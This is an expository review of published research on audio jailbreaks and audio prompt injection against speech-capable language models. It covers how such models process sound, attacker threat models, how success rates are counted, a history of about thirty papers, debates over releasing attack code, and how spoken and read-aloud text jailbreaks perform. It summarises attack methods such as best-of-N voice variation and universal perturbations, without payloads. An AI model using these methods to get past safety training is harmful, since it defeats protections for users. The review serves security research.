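# Audio jailbreaks of speech-capable language models: what public research has shown and what it has not tested

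## How language models take in sound, and what counts as an audio jailbreak

An audio-language model accepts sound, usually speech, as input and answers in text, speech or both. Voice chat in ChatGPT and Google's Gemini runs on such models, as do voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft, according to Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. Some of these agents can call outside tools, so a spoken sentence may lead them to search the web or send an email. Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with violence or fraud. An audio jailbreak is a sound input that leads a model to give an answer its safety rules forbid.

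Much of what makes such attacks possible, or hard to filter, depends on what the language model actually receives when someone speaks to it.

### From waveform to answer

A microphone records speech as a waveform, a series of numbers that track air pressure over time. Speech-capable models commonly use 16,000 numbers per second, so a five-second request for a lentil soup recipe becomes 80,000 numbers, though its transcript would be perhaps a dozen words.

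A cascaded model first transcribes speech to text, then passes only the text to a language model. If the answer is to be spoken, a text-to-speech program reads it out. According to *AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025), running the programs one after another causes delay, errors accumulate, interaction is stiff, and everything in the sound except the words is lost. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) still describes the cascade as a strong baseline for many tasks, but gives sarcasm as an example of where it falls short, because tone can reverse the meaning of the words and the transcript omits tone.

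In an end-to-end model, the language model receives a representation of the sound itself, with no transcript in between. Arora and colleagues give a general scheme which, for a model that answers in text, comes down to this:

next token = LanguageModel( Adapter( Encoder( waveform ) ), text )

The encoder turns the waveform into a shorter sequence of representations. The adapter converts these into vectors the same size as those the language model uses for text. The language model then processes the sound and text together and generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

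Most end-to-end models use continuous representations, meaning vectors whose entries can take any value. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives figures for one such model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni. The system first computes a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. The soup request fills about 500 columns. The audio encoder condenses these sixteenfold, so each vector it outputs covers about 160 milliseconds, and about 31 vectors represent the whole request. According to *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025), two popular forms of adapter are a small neural network that resizes the encoder's vectors and a Q-Former, which uses a set of learned queries to extract intermediate representations from them.

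Other models use discrete audio tokens. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an open Swiss model of the same name. Its codec, a type of program first built to compress audio, replaces every 600 samples of a 24,000-sample-a-second waveform with one of 4,096 numbered codes. That makes 40 tokens a second, or 200 for the soup request. The codes are extra entries in the model's vocabulary, and the model processes them as it processes text. Codec tokens preserve acoustic detail, whereas phonetic tokens, another kind of discrete token, drop much of what is particular to the speaker, as Arora and colleagues explain. Some developers combine continuous and discrete representations. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a model with a continuous encoder and a discrete tokenizer, each producing 25 units a second.

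To produce output, Qwen3.5-Omni has one component that writes text and another that speaks it, while Apertus 1.5 answers only in text. The term "cascaded" has no settled meaning, and *WavChat* (2024), a survey of spoken dialogue models, applies it to any system whose language model can only generate text. By that definition Apertus 1.5 is cascaded, although its language model takes in speech without a transcript. For jailbreaks, it is better to classify systems by how they handle input, because that is where the attack enters.

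### Where safety measures act

A developer can add safeguards to the input before it reaches the language model, align the model itself, and filter its output (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*).

In a cascaded model, an input filter can check the transcript before the language model receives the same text, including any recognition errors. An end-to-end model has no transcript to check, so a developer who wants to reuse a text filter must run a separate speech recogniser alongside it. The filter then checks the recogniser's transcript, while the language model processes the audio itself. The transcript leaves out tone, the speaker's voice and music. Where the recogniser fails, the filter may get a garbled line or nothing at all, while the language model still responds to the sound. Chen, Song and colleagues report that jailbreak audio which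 a recogniser cannot transcribe correctly can pass text-based filtering for this reason. If the model writes its answer as text, an output filter can still check that answer, whatever the input was.

A model can also accept speech without having had all of its safety training in speech. Apertus is only one case of this, but it is unusually well documented. Xu and colleagues used audio when they extended the model's pretraining, and again in supervised finetuning, where the model learns from example conversations. For the finetuning, they converted roughly 640,000 text conversations into ones with spoken user turns, so that the assistant's behaviour would carry over to spoken instructions. The reinforcement learning that followed used text and images but no sound. The final stages used only text. They consisted of preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers,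 and, for the smaller of the two released models, alignment with the project's published charter. Any refusal the model learned only in those final stages has to carry over to sound without audio training. The team's pre-release check for injected instructions used text inside images, not sound.

### Jailbreaks, adversarial examples and injected instructions

Three kinds of attack on sound-processing systems often go by overlapping names. Harmless examples separate them well enough.

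- **Adversarial example against speech recognition.** Someone says "turn on the kitchen light" over a faint, specially computed noise, and the recogniser writes "turn off the kitchen light". The transcript is wrong. Nobody has asked for anything forbidden, and the recogniser has no rules to break.
- **Audio jailbreak.** A school has told its spoken maths tutor never to give away final answers. A pupil asks for one, gets a refusal, then asks again in a different manner of speaking and gets the number. (The school's rule stands in here for a safety rule.) The pupil is both the user and the attacker.
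- **Audio prompt injection.** An employee asks an assistant to transcribe a meeting recording. One participant has put a sound into the recording that makes the assistant recite a poem instead. A third party's sound has made the model follow an instruction which its user never gave.

Audio jailbreaks differ from the older adversarial examples partly in difficulty. Someone attacking a speech recogniser can specify the entire false transcript, but the jailbreaks that Chen, Song and colleagues compute specify only the opening words of the answer and work only if the model continues in keeping with them. Prompt injection need not produce anything that a safety judge would object to. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out that the answer may comply with every safety policy and still do damage, for example by leaking the user's information or disabling the service.

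Papers use these labels differently. Chen, Wang and colleagues treat jailbreaking as the "direct" form of prompt injection and call the third-party attack "indirect". Chen, Song and colleagues use "jailbreak" even when a stranger adds sound to somebody else's request, and they count merely unhelpful answers among the attacker's aims. Under the definitions used above, a stranger's sound that obtains a forbidden answer is both a jailbreak and an injection, while one that only makes the assistant useless is just an injection. A "jailbreak" figure that includes cases of the second kind therefore covers more than broken safety rules.

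### What the attacker knows and what the attacker controls

In a white-box study, the researcher has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the sound would alter the answer. Chen, Song and colleagues assume that a white-box attacker also knows the vocabulary, the tokenizer and the generation method. Many models choose their words partly at random, so even an attacker with full access can't predict exactly what they will say. In a black-box study, the researcher can only send inputs and read outputs.

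With grey-box access, the researcher knows only part of the system. Feng and colleagues use the term for an attack on the audio encoder. This case is realistic because developers often reuse public encoders. The encoder in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni*, for example, derives from Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI has released. Someone could therefore study a closely related encoder without having access to the language model.

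A black-box attacker can also prepare a sound on a different, open model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it works on a model or in a medium other than the one it was made for. Chen, Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker has white-box access, arguing that many providers publish their models' weights or release closely related variants.

Attackers differ in how much of the request they control, separately from how much they know about the model. If an attacker controls the whole request, as a user seeking a forbidden answer does, the model receives only the attacker's sound. Other attackers can only add sound after an innocent user's speech, without knowing in advance what the user will say. Chen, Song and colleagues call these the strong and the weak adversary, and they imagine the weak one near a smart speaker at home, in a meeting room or beside a public information kiosk.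 Chen, Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who has tampered with a recording that the user submits but cannot control the user's own instruction.

An attacker in the weaker position, who can only add sound to someone else's request, has a harder task. The attacker cannot tailor a perturbation (a change added to a sound signal) to words nobody has spoken yet, so they need a universal perturbation, which works on many different requests. It must also work without precise timing, since the attacker does not know when the user will stop talking. The user is present and may notice the sound. If the sound has to travel from a loudspeaker to a microphone, which researchers call over-the-air playback, echoes and other distortions change it on the way. Someone who uploads a file to jailbreak a model for their own purposes faces none of these problems, so a high success rate in that setting is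 little evidence of what a stranger in the room could do.

### How researchers count successes

The usual measure is the success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a forbidden answer. A judge, which may be a person or a language model, looks at each request and answer and returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Feng and colleagues define the rate as the mean of these verdicts over *n* requests:

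success rate = (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + … + *E*ₙ) / *n*

The benign refusal rate is calculated the same way. A tester sends *m* harmless requests and records *R* as 1 for each request that the model or its safeguards refuse, and 0 otherwise. The rate is the sum of the *R* values divided by *m*.

If a tester sends ten harmful requests and the judge finds three harmful answers, the attack's success rate is 30 per cent. If the same model refuses two of ten harmless requests, its benign refusal rate is 20 per cent. Adding a filter might lower the success rate to 10 per cent but raise the benign refusal rate to 50 per cent. The success rate alone cannot rank defences, because a model that refused everything would have a success rate of 0 and a benign refusal rate of 100 per cent. The benign refusal rate is also incomplete because, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, it does not measure whether the answers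 the model does give are any good.

Sample size also matters, because with ten requests a single verdict moves the rate by ten percentage points. Chen, Song and colleagues used 50 harmful requests in their preliminary comparison of text and speech, so each verdict moved the rate by two points. Feng and colleagues used 100 requests.

Whether a jailbreak counts as successful depends on the judge. If a model misunderstands a harmful request and replies with nonsense, a judge that looks only for refusals will count a success, but one that checks whether the answer would help anyone do harm will not. Feng and colleagues apply the stricter kind of standard, under which an answer is unsafe if it materially increases harm or otherwise breaks the stated policy. They compared their language-model judge with human annotators, but warn that borderline cases may still reflect the judge's bias or its interpretation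 of the policy. Xu and colleagues note that, for any benchmark whose prescribed judge they replaced, the absolute scores are not directly comparable with the original leaderboard. Assessments of models that speak can also miss how an answer is delivered. Chen, Wang and colleagues, for example, reduce the output to text when they assess a model's behaviour.

The number of tries can change the success rate even more. In best-of-N sampling, an attacker sends randomly altered versions of one request until one obtains a forbidden answer, and the request counts as a success if any version works. Across ten open models, Feng and colleagues measured a success rate of 7.1 per cent for plain spoken requests with a single try each. When they allowed 20 versions of each request, in varying voices and manners of speaking, the rate was 45.8 per cent. This comparison does not separate the effect of altering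 the speech from the effect of having more tries. If every try had an independent 7.1 per cent chance, at least one of 20 tries would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − 0.071)²⁰, or about 77 per cent, even without alterations. The measured rate is well below that, probably because the chances are very uneven, with some models refusing some requests on all 20 tries while other combinations of model and request give a forbidden answer early.

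## How much has been published, and why attack code is seldom released

The earliest work that later authors count as an audio jailbreak is a 2023 paper on instructions hidden in images and sounds. By May 2026, Feng and colleagues at National Taiwan University could cite about 30 papers on attacks alone. Whether anyone else can repeat those attacks depends on what the authors released with their papers.

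### From one paper to about thirty

According to Chen, Song and colleagues, *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) covers one audio-language model, to which a user submits a recording and a written question about it. By the definitions used here, this is closer to audio prompt injection than to a jailbreak, as its title indicates. But Chen, Song and colleagues list it as a jailbreak, so where the field begins depends partly on how papers are labelled.

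According to Chen, Song and colleagues, much of the later work has followed the approaches of two 2024 papers. In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues used gradients to compute perturbations against two models. In *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*, Shen, Wu and colleagues wrote requests into short fictional stories and used text-to-speech to deliver them to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a method that needs no gradients.

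Two more papers appeared in December 2024. *AdvWave*, by Kang, Xu and Li, extended computed attacks to models that use discrete audio tokens, where gradients do not pass directly from the answer to the sound. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues tested repeated sampling on text, images and sound, using four audio-language models for the sound tests. They came across the method while testing audio models, which had resisted simpler attacks and which they describe as "essentially black-box".

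Several more papers followed in spring 2025. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr studied languages and accents in a project called Multi-AudioJail. *Audio Jailbreak Attacks* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2025) targeted a single open model, SpeechGPT. Chen, Song and colleagues wrote *AUDIOJAILBREAK*. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, a common set of requests and attacks for comparing models, and lists three other benchmarks as concurrent work. One of those three is titled *Audio Jailbreak* and is easy to confuse with *Audio Jailbreak Attacks* and *AUDIOJAILBREAK*.

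Later studies also covered more models. The first three papers covered one or two audio models each, *AdvWave* and *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* covered four each, and *AUDIOJAILBREAK* and *JALMBench* covered twelve each. One of the 2026 papers, *Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues), is about harmful requests set inside a spoken narrative.

Chen, Song and colleagues write that there are "much fewer studies" of audio jailbreaks than of text ones, and they list seven as all the prior audio jailbreak attacks. Six are the works above by Bagdasaryan, Peri, Shen, Kang, Roh, Ma and their colleagues. The seventh, which they call "Unveiling", turned existing text jailbreaks into speech for GPT-4o. The list was already incomplete when they drew it up. It omits *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* and a 2024 paper by Yang and colleagues that Hughes and colleagues cite for jailbreaking audio models with added noise.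 It also omits a February 2025 preprint by Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins on audio jailbreaks described in its title as "stealthy, universal and robust". This last omission matters most because Chen, Song and colleagues say that every earlier attack had to be made afresh for each request, whereas a universal attack can be reused.

The survey by Feng and colleagues is much wider. Its section on attacks cites 30 works that involve attacking speech models in some way. The bibliography dates three of them to 2024, 13 to 2025 and 14 to 2026, though at least four of those 14 had already come out as preprints in 2025. The 30 include five of the seven works in the earlier list. Adding the other two and *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which Feng and colleagues use in their experiments but leave out of that section, brings the total to 33. This total is loose because it includes a paper on attacking the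 speech recogniser Whisper and another on planting a weakness during training rather than attacking a finished model.

Some research on audio jailbreaks had been published by 2025, and in 2026 it is no longer scarce. Work that other people can rerun and compare is still much harder to find.

### Claims to be first

Ma and colleagues call their attack the first white-box attack on the speech interface of a safety-trained multimodal model, and their paper the first systematic study of such attacks. But Peri and colleagues had already computed perturbations from gradients in 2024. Of the earlier work on audio jailbreaks, Ma and colleagues cite only the paper by Shen and colleagues.

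The word "white-box" is also doubtful here. Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who has the programs that convert speech to tokens and tokens back to speech, and who can see the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from a chosen answer. The attacker does not have the model's weights or gradients. This is grey-box access in the terms used in this reference, and the paper does not show what an attacker with the full weights could do.

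Chen, Song and colleagues qualify their claim more carefully, saying they are the first to show that GPT-4o-Audio is vulnerable to an attacker who can only add sound after a user's request. Hughes and colleagues had already jailbroken GPT-4o through its voice interface, but they controlled the whole request, so the two results do not conflict. Peng and colleagues claim to be the first to evaluate a diverse set of existing attacks together with defences carried over from other models. This claim is narrow enough to hold despite the three concurrent benchmarks, which Peng and colleagues say covered only altered audio or variations in language and accent. They also write that nobody had yet explored defences designed for audio jailbreaks, but Feng and colleagues list many, including one that Peri and colleagues tested in the same 2024 paper as their attack.

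Several of these groups were writing within weeks of one another and could hardly have cited work that had not appeared, so it would be unfair to blame all this on carelessness. But it does suggest that the groups had little contact. Feng and colleagues say the research has developed along "partially disconnected threads", with different models, requests, attack budgets and criteria.

Their own survey seems to mix up some of these papers. It credits the stealth strategies of "AudioJailbreak" to the benchmark paper *Audio Jailbreak*, although such strategies are a main contribution of Chen, Song and colleagues. It also cites *Now You Hear Me* as evidence that emotion and accent can trigger weaknesses planted in training. This too looks like a mix-up, because the experiments in *Now You Hear Me* include GPT-4o Realtime and Gemini 2.0 Flash, commercial services whose training the researchers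 did not control.

### What the authors released

The table follows the history above. The last column gives the release statement from each paper that has one. These statements show what the researchers announced at the time of writing, and the code may since have changed or disappeared. "Unconfirmed" means the question is open, and some of those researchers may well have published their code.

| Work | Access to the model | Audio models tested | Release |
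|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2023) | White-box | 1 | Unconfirmed |
| Peri and colleagues, *SpeechGuard* (2024) | White-box | 2 | Unconfirmed |
| Shen and colleagues (2024) | Black-box | GPT-4o | Unconfirmed |
| Kang and colleagues, *AdvWave* (2024) | White-box and black-box | 4 | Not open-sourced, according to Chen, Song and colleagues |
| Hughes and colleagues | Black-box | Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o Realtime, DiVA | Human recordings of the harmful requests, in an open-source repository |
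| Roh and colleagues, Multi-AudioJail (2025) | Black-box | 5 | Access restricted, according to Chen, Song and colleagues |
| Ma and colleagues | Grey-box, though the authors call it white-box | SpeechGPT | Code |
| Chen, Song and colleagues | White-box, with transfer to models treated as unknown | 12, including GPT-4o-Audio | Implementation and audio samples |
| Peng and colleagues | Mainly black-box, some white-box | 12, including GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Code and dataset |
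| *Now You Hear Me* | Black-box, at least for the two commercial models | GPT-4o Realtime, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen2.5-Omni | Unconfirmed |
| Feng and colleagues | Black-box | 10 open models | Optimised audio, attack automation and reusable tools withheld |

Five of these papers themselves state clearly whether they are releasing material, and four of the five announce a release. "Seldom" therefore looks too strong for these papers, though eleven works chosen for their prominence cannot establish a rate for a field of thirty or more. "Released" can also mean quite different things. The recordings that Hughes and colleagues mention are unaltered readings of the requests, which anyone could have commissioned, while the dataset of Peng and colleagues includes 229,857 recordings produced by four attack methods. Checking an attack may require the software that made the sounds, the sounds themselves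 and the model's answers, and a release announced as "code" may not include all three.

Closed code has already affected which attacks researchers compare. Of the seven earlier attacks on their list, Chen, Song and colleagues ran only three as baselines, those of Bagdasaryan, Peri, Shen and their colleagues. They left out *AdvWave* because it had not been released as open source and was hard to reproduce. They left out Multi-AudioJail partly because access to it was restricted and partly because they had already tested a multilingual attack. They also omitted "Unveiling" because its methods came from text jailbreaks they had tried separately.

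Chen, Song and colleagues left out the last attack, by Ma and colleagues, because it was too specific to one model, not because of secrecy. Ma and colleagues announced their code, but the attack depends on the particular tokens that SpeechGPT uses, and they list transfer to other architectures as future work. Public code therefore does not guarantee that an attack can be used on other models.

Other researchers have used *AdvWave* even though its code was withheld. Peng and colleagues ran its white-box and black-box forms, and it is one of the eight attacks their framework supports. *Now You Hear Me* also uses it as a baseline. Without a reference implementation, though, it is difficult to tell whether two groups that report results for *AdvWave* ran the same attack.

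### What researchers on text jailbreaks share

Researchers who study text jailbreaks have had shared tools since 2024. *HarmBench*, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, is a standard framework for testing attacks and refusals. *JailbreakBench*, by Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, is an open benchmark, and its data are under the MIT licence, which permits almost any reuse.

Audio researchers rely heavily on two open text benchmarks, *HarmBench* and *JailbreakBench*. Hughes and colleagues took 159 requests from *HarmBench* and used its grading instructions. Chen, Song and colleagues used the *HarmBench* classifier to judge attacks that seek forbidden answers. Feng and colleagues converted 100 harmful and 100 benign requests from *JailbreakBench* into speech, and Peng and colleagues drew on both benchmarks and two other collections. The benchmarks supply much of what an audio study needs, including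 the requests and a way to judge the answers. They contain no voices, recordings or connections to models that accept sound, so each audio team has tended to build its own.

*JALMBench* comes closest to filling that gap. Users can add a model, dataset or defence by writing one component to a common pattern. Its size also gives an idea of the extra work that sound involves. Peng and colleagues started with 246 written requests and ended with 245,355 recordings, nearly a thousand per request and more than 1,000 hours in all. Repeated sampling alone, at 600 altered versions per request, accounts for 147,600 of them, about 60 per cent. A team that wants everyone to test on identical audio has to make, store and distribute the recordings, whereas a text benchmark can store each request in one line and let the user's computer generate variants with little computation.

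### Documented reasons for scarcity, and guesses

Only one paper in the table gives concern about misuse as its reason for withholding material. Feng and colleagues say they release no optimised audio, attack automation or reusable tools because these "would substantially lower the barrier for misuse". However, their appendix includes the instructions they gave a language model for rewriting requests and the full range of voice characteristics they varied. Someone with programming experience could rebuild a good part of the software from the description.

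Peng and colleagues say the field had no common framework or large dataset because studies implemented attacks inconsistently and text-to-speech services were expensive. Citing the cost, they used only one randomly chosen template from a well-known family of text jailbreaks that has more than 1,400. Recording all 246 requests with 1,400 templates would have produced 344,400 recordings, more than the entire benchmark now contains.

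Generating speech has probably become less of an obstacle since then. Feng and colleagues used an open text-to-speech model on a single RTX 3090, a graphics card sold for home computers. Producing 20 spoken versions of one request took about 43 seconds, or roughly 72 minutes for the 2,000 versions they needed. Inconsistent implementations are harder to fix, because somebody has to do the unrewarding work of making other people's attacks run in one place.

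Price and usage limits also restrict tests of commercial models. Hughes and colleagues allowed up to 7,200 altered recordings for each of 159 requests, which could mean more than 1.1 million calls for one model, though they stopped on a request once an attempt succeeded. They cite cost as the reason they did not test repeated sampling combined with another jailbreak on GPT-4o's voice interface. In a separate experiment on single alterations, they obtained GPT-4o results for only 74 of the 159 requests because of OpenAI's rate limits. Both gaps concern the best-known commercial voice model of the time, even though the project had outside funding for computing. A university group without such funding would presumably have had to cut more.

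Besides money, the project needed access to the interface of OpenAI's advanced voice mode and engineering support, for which Hughes and colleagues thank two people in their acknowledgements. Several of the researchers also worked at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and Anthropic contributed funding and computing credits. This does not make their results suspect, but another team trying to repeat them could not count on the same help.

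Undisclosed architectures also restrict research. Hughes and colleagues could not establish whether GPT-4o's voice mode uses continuous representations or discrete tokens. Their tests suggested that it has voice activity detection, a component that decides whether somebody is speaking, and that this limits how it responds to sounds other than speech. If an attack with background noise fails on such a system, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the language model resisted the noise or never received it. This secrecy rules out white-box work on the commercial model itself, but not black-box work. Hughes and colleagues say an important reason they turned to repeated sampling, which needs no inside knowledge, was that these models are closed.

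Costs, rate limits and undisclosed designs explain why some experiments are missing, but not why a team would withhold the code for an experiment it has finished. Chen, Song and colleagues report only that *AdvWave* is not open-sourced and that Multi-AudioJail restricts access. Either team may have feared misuse, had untidy code, been bound by an employer's rules or been preparing a second paper. The later papers' remarks do not establish the reason.

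Licences could also make a team hesitate to distribute a package that bundles several models, though the link to withheld code is again a guess. Feng and colleagues found no explicit licence for one of their ten models, DeSTA2.5-Audio, and advise caution in using it. The licence for another, Audio Flamingo 3, restricts its weights to non-commercial use. Feng and colleagues mention these terms only as conditions of use, and cite misuse as their reason for withholding material.

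### Whether to publish attack tools

The most direct argument for open release is that other researchers need to be able to check the results. Some of the published figures need checking. Ma and colleagues give an average success rate of 0.30 for plain harmful speech in their text, but the average in their table is 0.23. They also report a rate of 0.95 for a category from which they say they drew ten questions. One try per question cannot produce that figure, so they must have counted repeated tries or something else the paper does not explain. Neither point overturns their main finding, and a reader with the code, the recordings and the individual verdicts could resolve both in an afternoon.

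Chance makes a published attack harder to check without the original materials. When Hughes and colleagues again sent altered recordings that had already worked once, they got a harmful answer only 15 per cent of the time on average. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence against a claim that the attack works. A proper test would require the recordings, the settings and a count of the attempts.

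Someone who favours withholding attack code can reply that results can be checked without publishing it. An independent laboratory, or reviewers bound to confidentiality, could rerun the attack and report whether it works. That would check the figures in a single paper, but it would do less for the next research group, which has to run the older attack alongside its own on newer models. Chen, Song and colleagues were in that position with *AdvWave*.

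A second argument for releasing attack code is that developers need it to test defences. Feng and colleagues want defences tested against attackers who adapt to them, because a fixed set of harmful prompts is too easy a test. A public archive of old recordings is not enough, since a filter might learn to recognise only those recordings. Testers need working attack software that they can aim at the new defence. They also need more than one kind of attack, because one speech filter in Feng and colleagues' experiments stopped nearly all attacks of one kind and hardly any of another. Hughes and colleagues add that successful attacks could be used to train safer models.

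One objection to releasing attack code is that it can be used against products as well as to test new defences. Researchers could send the code privately to the few developers of large commercial models, but many more people build on open models, often in small teams, and nobody has a list of them. Private sharing would tend to protect the companies that already have the largest security staffs.

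Feng and colleagues' concern about lowering the barrier applies more to some materials than to others. Repeated sampling uses ordinary changes to sound, and the published description is nearly enough to reproduce it, so keeping the script private would delay a competent programmer by perhaps a few days. A finished recording with a universal perturbation lowers the barrier more, because people can play it without the suitable model, computing time and expertise needed to make one. The case for keeping the recording private is therefore stronger.

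Supporters of full release can answer that such a recording may work only on the model it was made for, and that publishing it might push the developer to act. Both points depend on the case. A company can change a hosted model or put a filter in front of it, but nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them, so those copies may stay vulnerable. A waiting period before publication, which gives a company time to prepare a fix, therefore does much less for an open model.

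Staged access is meant to combine some of the benefits of releasing and withholding attack material. Researchers first warn the developer, then share the material with people whose identity and purpose they have checked, and may publish it later. The first step, called coordinated disclosure, is the usual practice for newly discovered software flaws. Feng and colleagues argue that this step did not apply to them because they tested only methods that others had already published.

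Staged access fails if authors answer requests slowly or turn down people they do not know, because the material is then in effect closed. Multi-AudioJail's absence from Chen, Song and colleagues' comparison may be a small example, but they also gave a second reason for it, so it is impossible to say how much the restriction mattered. A benchmark team could reduce the problem by holding the sensitive recordings itself and testing submitted models on them. Outsiders would then get comparable scores without receiving the attack audio, but they would have to trust the team's setup, and defenders could not adapt the attacks themselves.

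## Harmful requests spoken aloud: wording, voice and accent

In the simplest black-box test of an audio-language model, a person or a text-to-speech program reads a harmful request aloud, with no signal processing, and a judge checks the answer. In a more ambitious version, the person or program instead reads a text jailbreak, which is a request already reworded to get past a text model's refusals.

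On a cascaded model, a plain harmful request and an elaborate text jailbreak should both work about as well spoken as typed, because the recogniser turns the speech back into text. The attack loses only what speech cannot carry, such as punctuation, layout and invented words. On an end-to-end model, a plain request may succeed more often in speech than in text if the model learned to refuse mainly from text. An elaborate jailbreak may succeed less often, because it relies on long and exact wording that the audio encoder may cut short or blur.

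### Plain requests

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, had Google's text-to-speech system read out 350 harmful questions and tried each one five times on five models. They used Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, to check the answers, and counted a question as successful if any of the five tries obtained a forbidden answer. The average success rate was 69.14 per cent on the four open models and below 2 per cent on Gemini 1.5 Pro. When each try was counted separately, the average for the open models was 51.4 per cent.

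Speech accounts for only part of the 69 per cent. Each recording came with a written instruction to produce detailed steps. To check the effect of that instruction, Yang and colleagues typed the same questions with and without a similar one. The table gives the success rate within five tries.

| Model | Typed question | Typed question with instruction | Spoken question with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
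| Qwen-Audio | 19.7% | 44.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 21.0% | 28.5% | 56.7% |
| SALMONN-7B | 32.8% | 63.9% | 67.3% |
| SALMONN-13B | 45.4% | 70.3% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Across the four open models, the written instruction raises the average from 29.7 to 51.7 per cent, and asking the question in speech raises it further, to 69.1 per cent. Most of that second rise comes from the two Qwen models. The SALMONN models build on Vicuna, a family of text models without safety training, so they already refused few requests.

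Sound can weaken refusals even when it contains no words. When Yang and colleagues typed the question and attached silence or random noise, Qwen-Audio's success rate changed by up to 32.58 percentage points. Some of the effect of speech on that model may therefore come from the mere presence of audio.

Other studies found much smaller effects. *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2025) reported average success rates across five models of 2.02 per cent for spoken English requests and 2.38 per cent for typed ones. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), six of ten models gave more unsafe answers to speech than to text, and the other four gave fewer.

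All three studies tested Qwen2-Audio, but their results differ. Its rate for spoken English requests was 28.1 per cent per try for Yang and colleagues, 1.9 per cent for Roh and colleagues and 1.8 per cent for Feng, Liu and colleagues. The judge cannot be the main reason for the gap between the first two groups, because both used Llama Guard 3. They also differed on plain typed questions, where Yang and colleagues measured 6.6 per cent and Roh and colleagues 1.0 per cent. The two groups used different collections of requests, which probably explains a good part of the difference. Yang and colleagues also asked for detailed steps and sampled the model's answers with more randomness than Feng, Liu and colleagues did.

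Counting only refusals can exaggerate the difference between spoken and typed requests. In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) scored five newer models' answers to plain requests in two ways. Judged by a search for phrases such as "I'm sorry", the models did not refuse 10 per cent of requests in text and 26 per cent in speech. But the mean harm score, which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how specific and convincing the forbidden answer is, rose only from 0.04 to 0.05. Feng, Liu and colleagues found a more extreme case in SALMONN-7B, which failed to refuse 19.8 per cent of typed requests and 87.0 per cent of spoken ones, yet its share of unsafe answers rose only from 23.7 to 28.1 per cent. Many of the extra non-refusals must have been useless or off the subject.

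### Text jailbreaks read aloud

Chen, Song and colleagues tested whether established text jailbreaks still work when a program reads them aloud. They combined 50 harmful requests with five attacks, four written by hand and one computed, and gave the audio to one cascaded and three end-to-end models. A request counted as a success if any of ten tries worked. The average success rate was 9.1 per cent on the end-to-end models, against 42.7 per cent on text models. On the end-to-end models, the hand-written attacks succeeded less often than the plain spoken requests.

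Length explains much of this failure. Recordings of the four hand-written attacks averaged between 41 and 136 seconds, but the encoder in many end-to-end models accepts only 30 seconds. In one example, Qwen2-Audio answered a question from the introduction and ignored the request at the end. SpeechGPT, which uses discrete audio tokens, has a limit of 512 tokens, but the recordings needed between about 1,200 and 4,100, at least eight times as many as the same words in text. The 9.1 per cent therefore partly reflects how much speech these models could take in, and it is not evidence that they would refuse requests they never received.

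The computed attack failed for another reason. It adds a string of near-nonsense to the request, and about 7 per cent of that string is punctuation, which cannot be pronounced. When Chen, Song and colleagues transcribed the spoken strings with a speech recogniser, the word error rate was 49 per cent. The attack was ineffective on the cascaded model, although the hand-written attacks still worked there.

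Chen, Yu and colleagues found much stronger transfer from text to speech. They converted three text jailbreaks into speech and tested them with 100 requests on Qwen2.5-Omni in two sizes, Qwen3-Omni, InteractiveOmni and a version of GPT-4o that accepts audio. Averaged over the models, the three jailbreaks had harm scores of 0.71, 0.87 and 0.82 in text, and 0.45, 0.61 and 0.70 in speech. Four attacks designed for audio scored between 0.23 and 0.62. On GPT-4o, a method that rewrites requests as persuasion scored 0.75 in text and 0.74 in speech.

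These harm scores are not success rates, so 0.70 and 9.1 per cent cannot be compared directly. It is fairer to compare text with speech within each study. When spoken, the attacks kept about a fifth of their effect in the study by Chen, Song and colleagues, and almost three quarters in the one by Chen, Yu and colleagues.

### Why the transfer results disagree

Neither the judges nor the number of tries explains that difference well. Each group judged text and speech the same way, so a strict judge should have lowered both figures. Chen, Song and colleagues allowed ten tries, which would tend to raise their success rates, yet they found the weaker transfer.

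Differences between models explain more. On InteractiveOmni, the persuasion method fell from 0.83 in text to 0.35 in speech, while on the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni it rose from 0.79 to 0.82. The text jailbreak matters too. The method that did worst of the three in speech relies on detailed formatting, which text-to-speech distorts, much as it lost the punctuation in the computed attack. That method still scored 0.74 in speech on Qwen3-Omni and 0.69 on GPT-4o, the newest and most capable models tested, so better models seem to recover more from a garbled reading.

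The two studies use different models and different text jailbreaks, so comparing them can't show which of the two explanations is right. To separate the explanations, someone would have to run the older attacks on the newer models and shorten those attacks to fit the older models.

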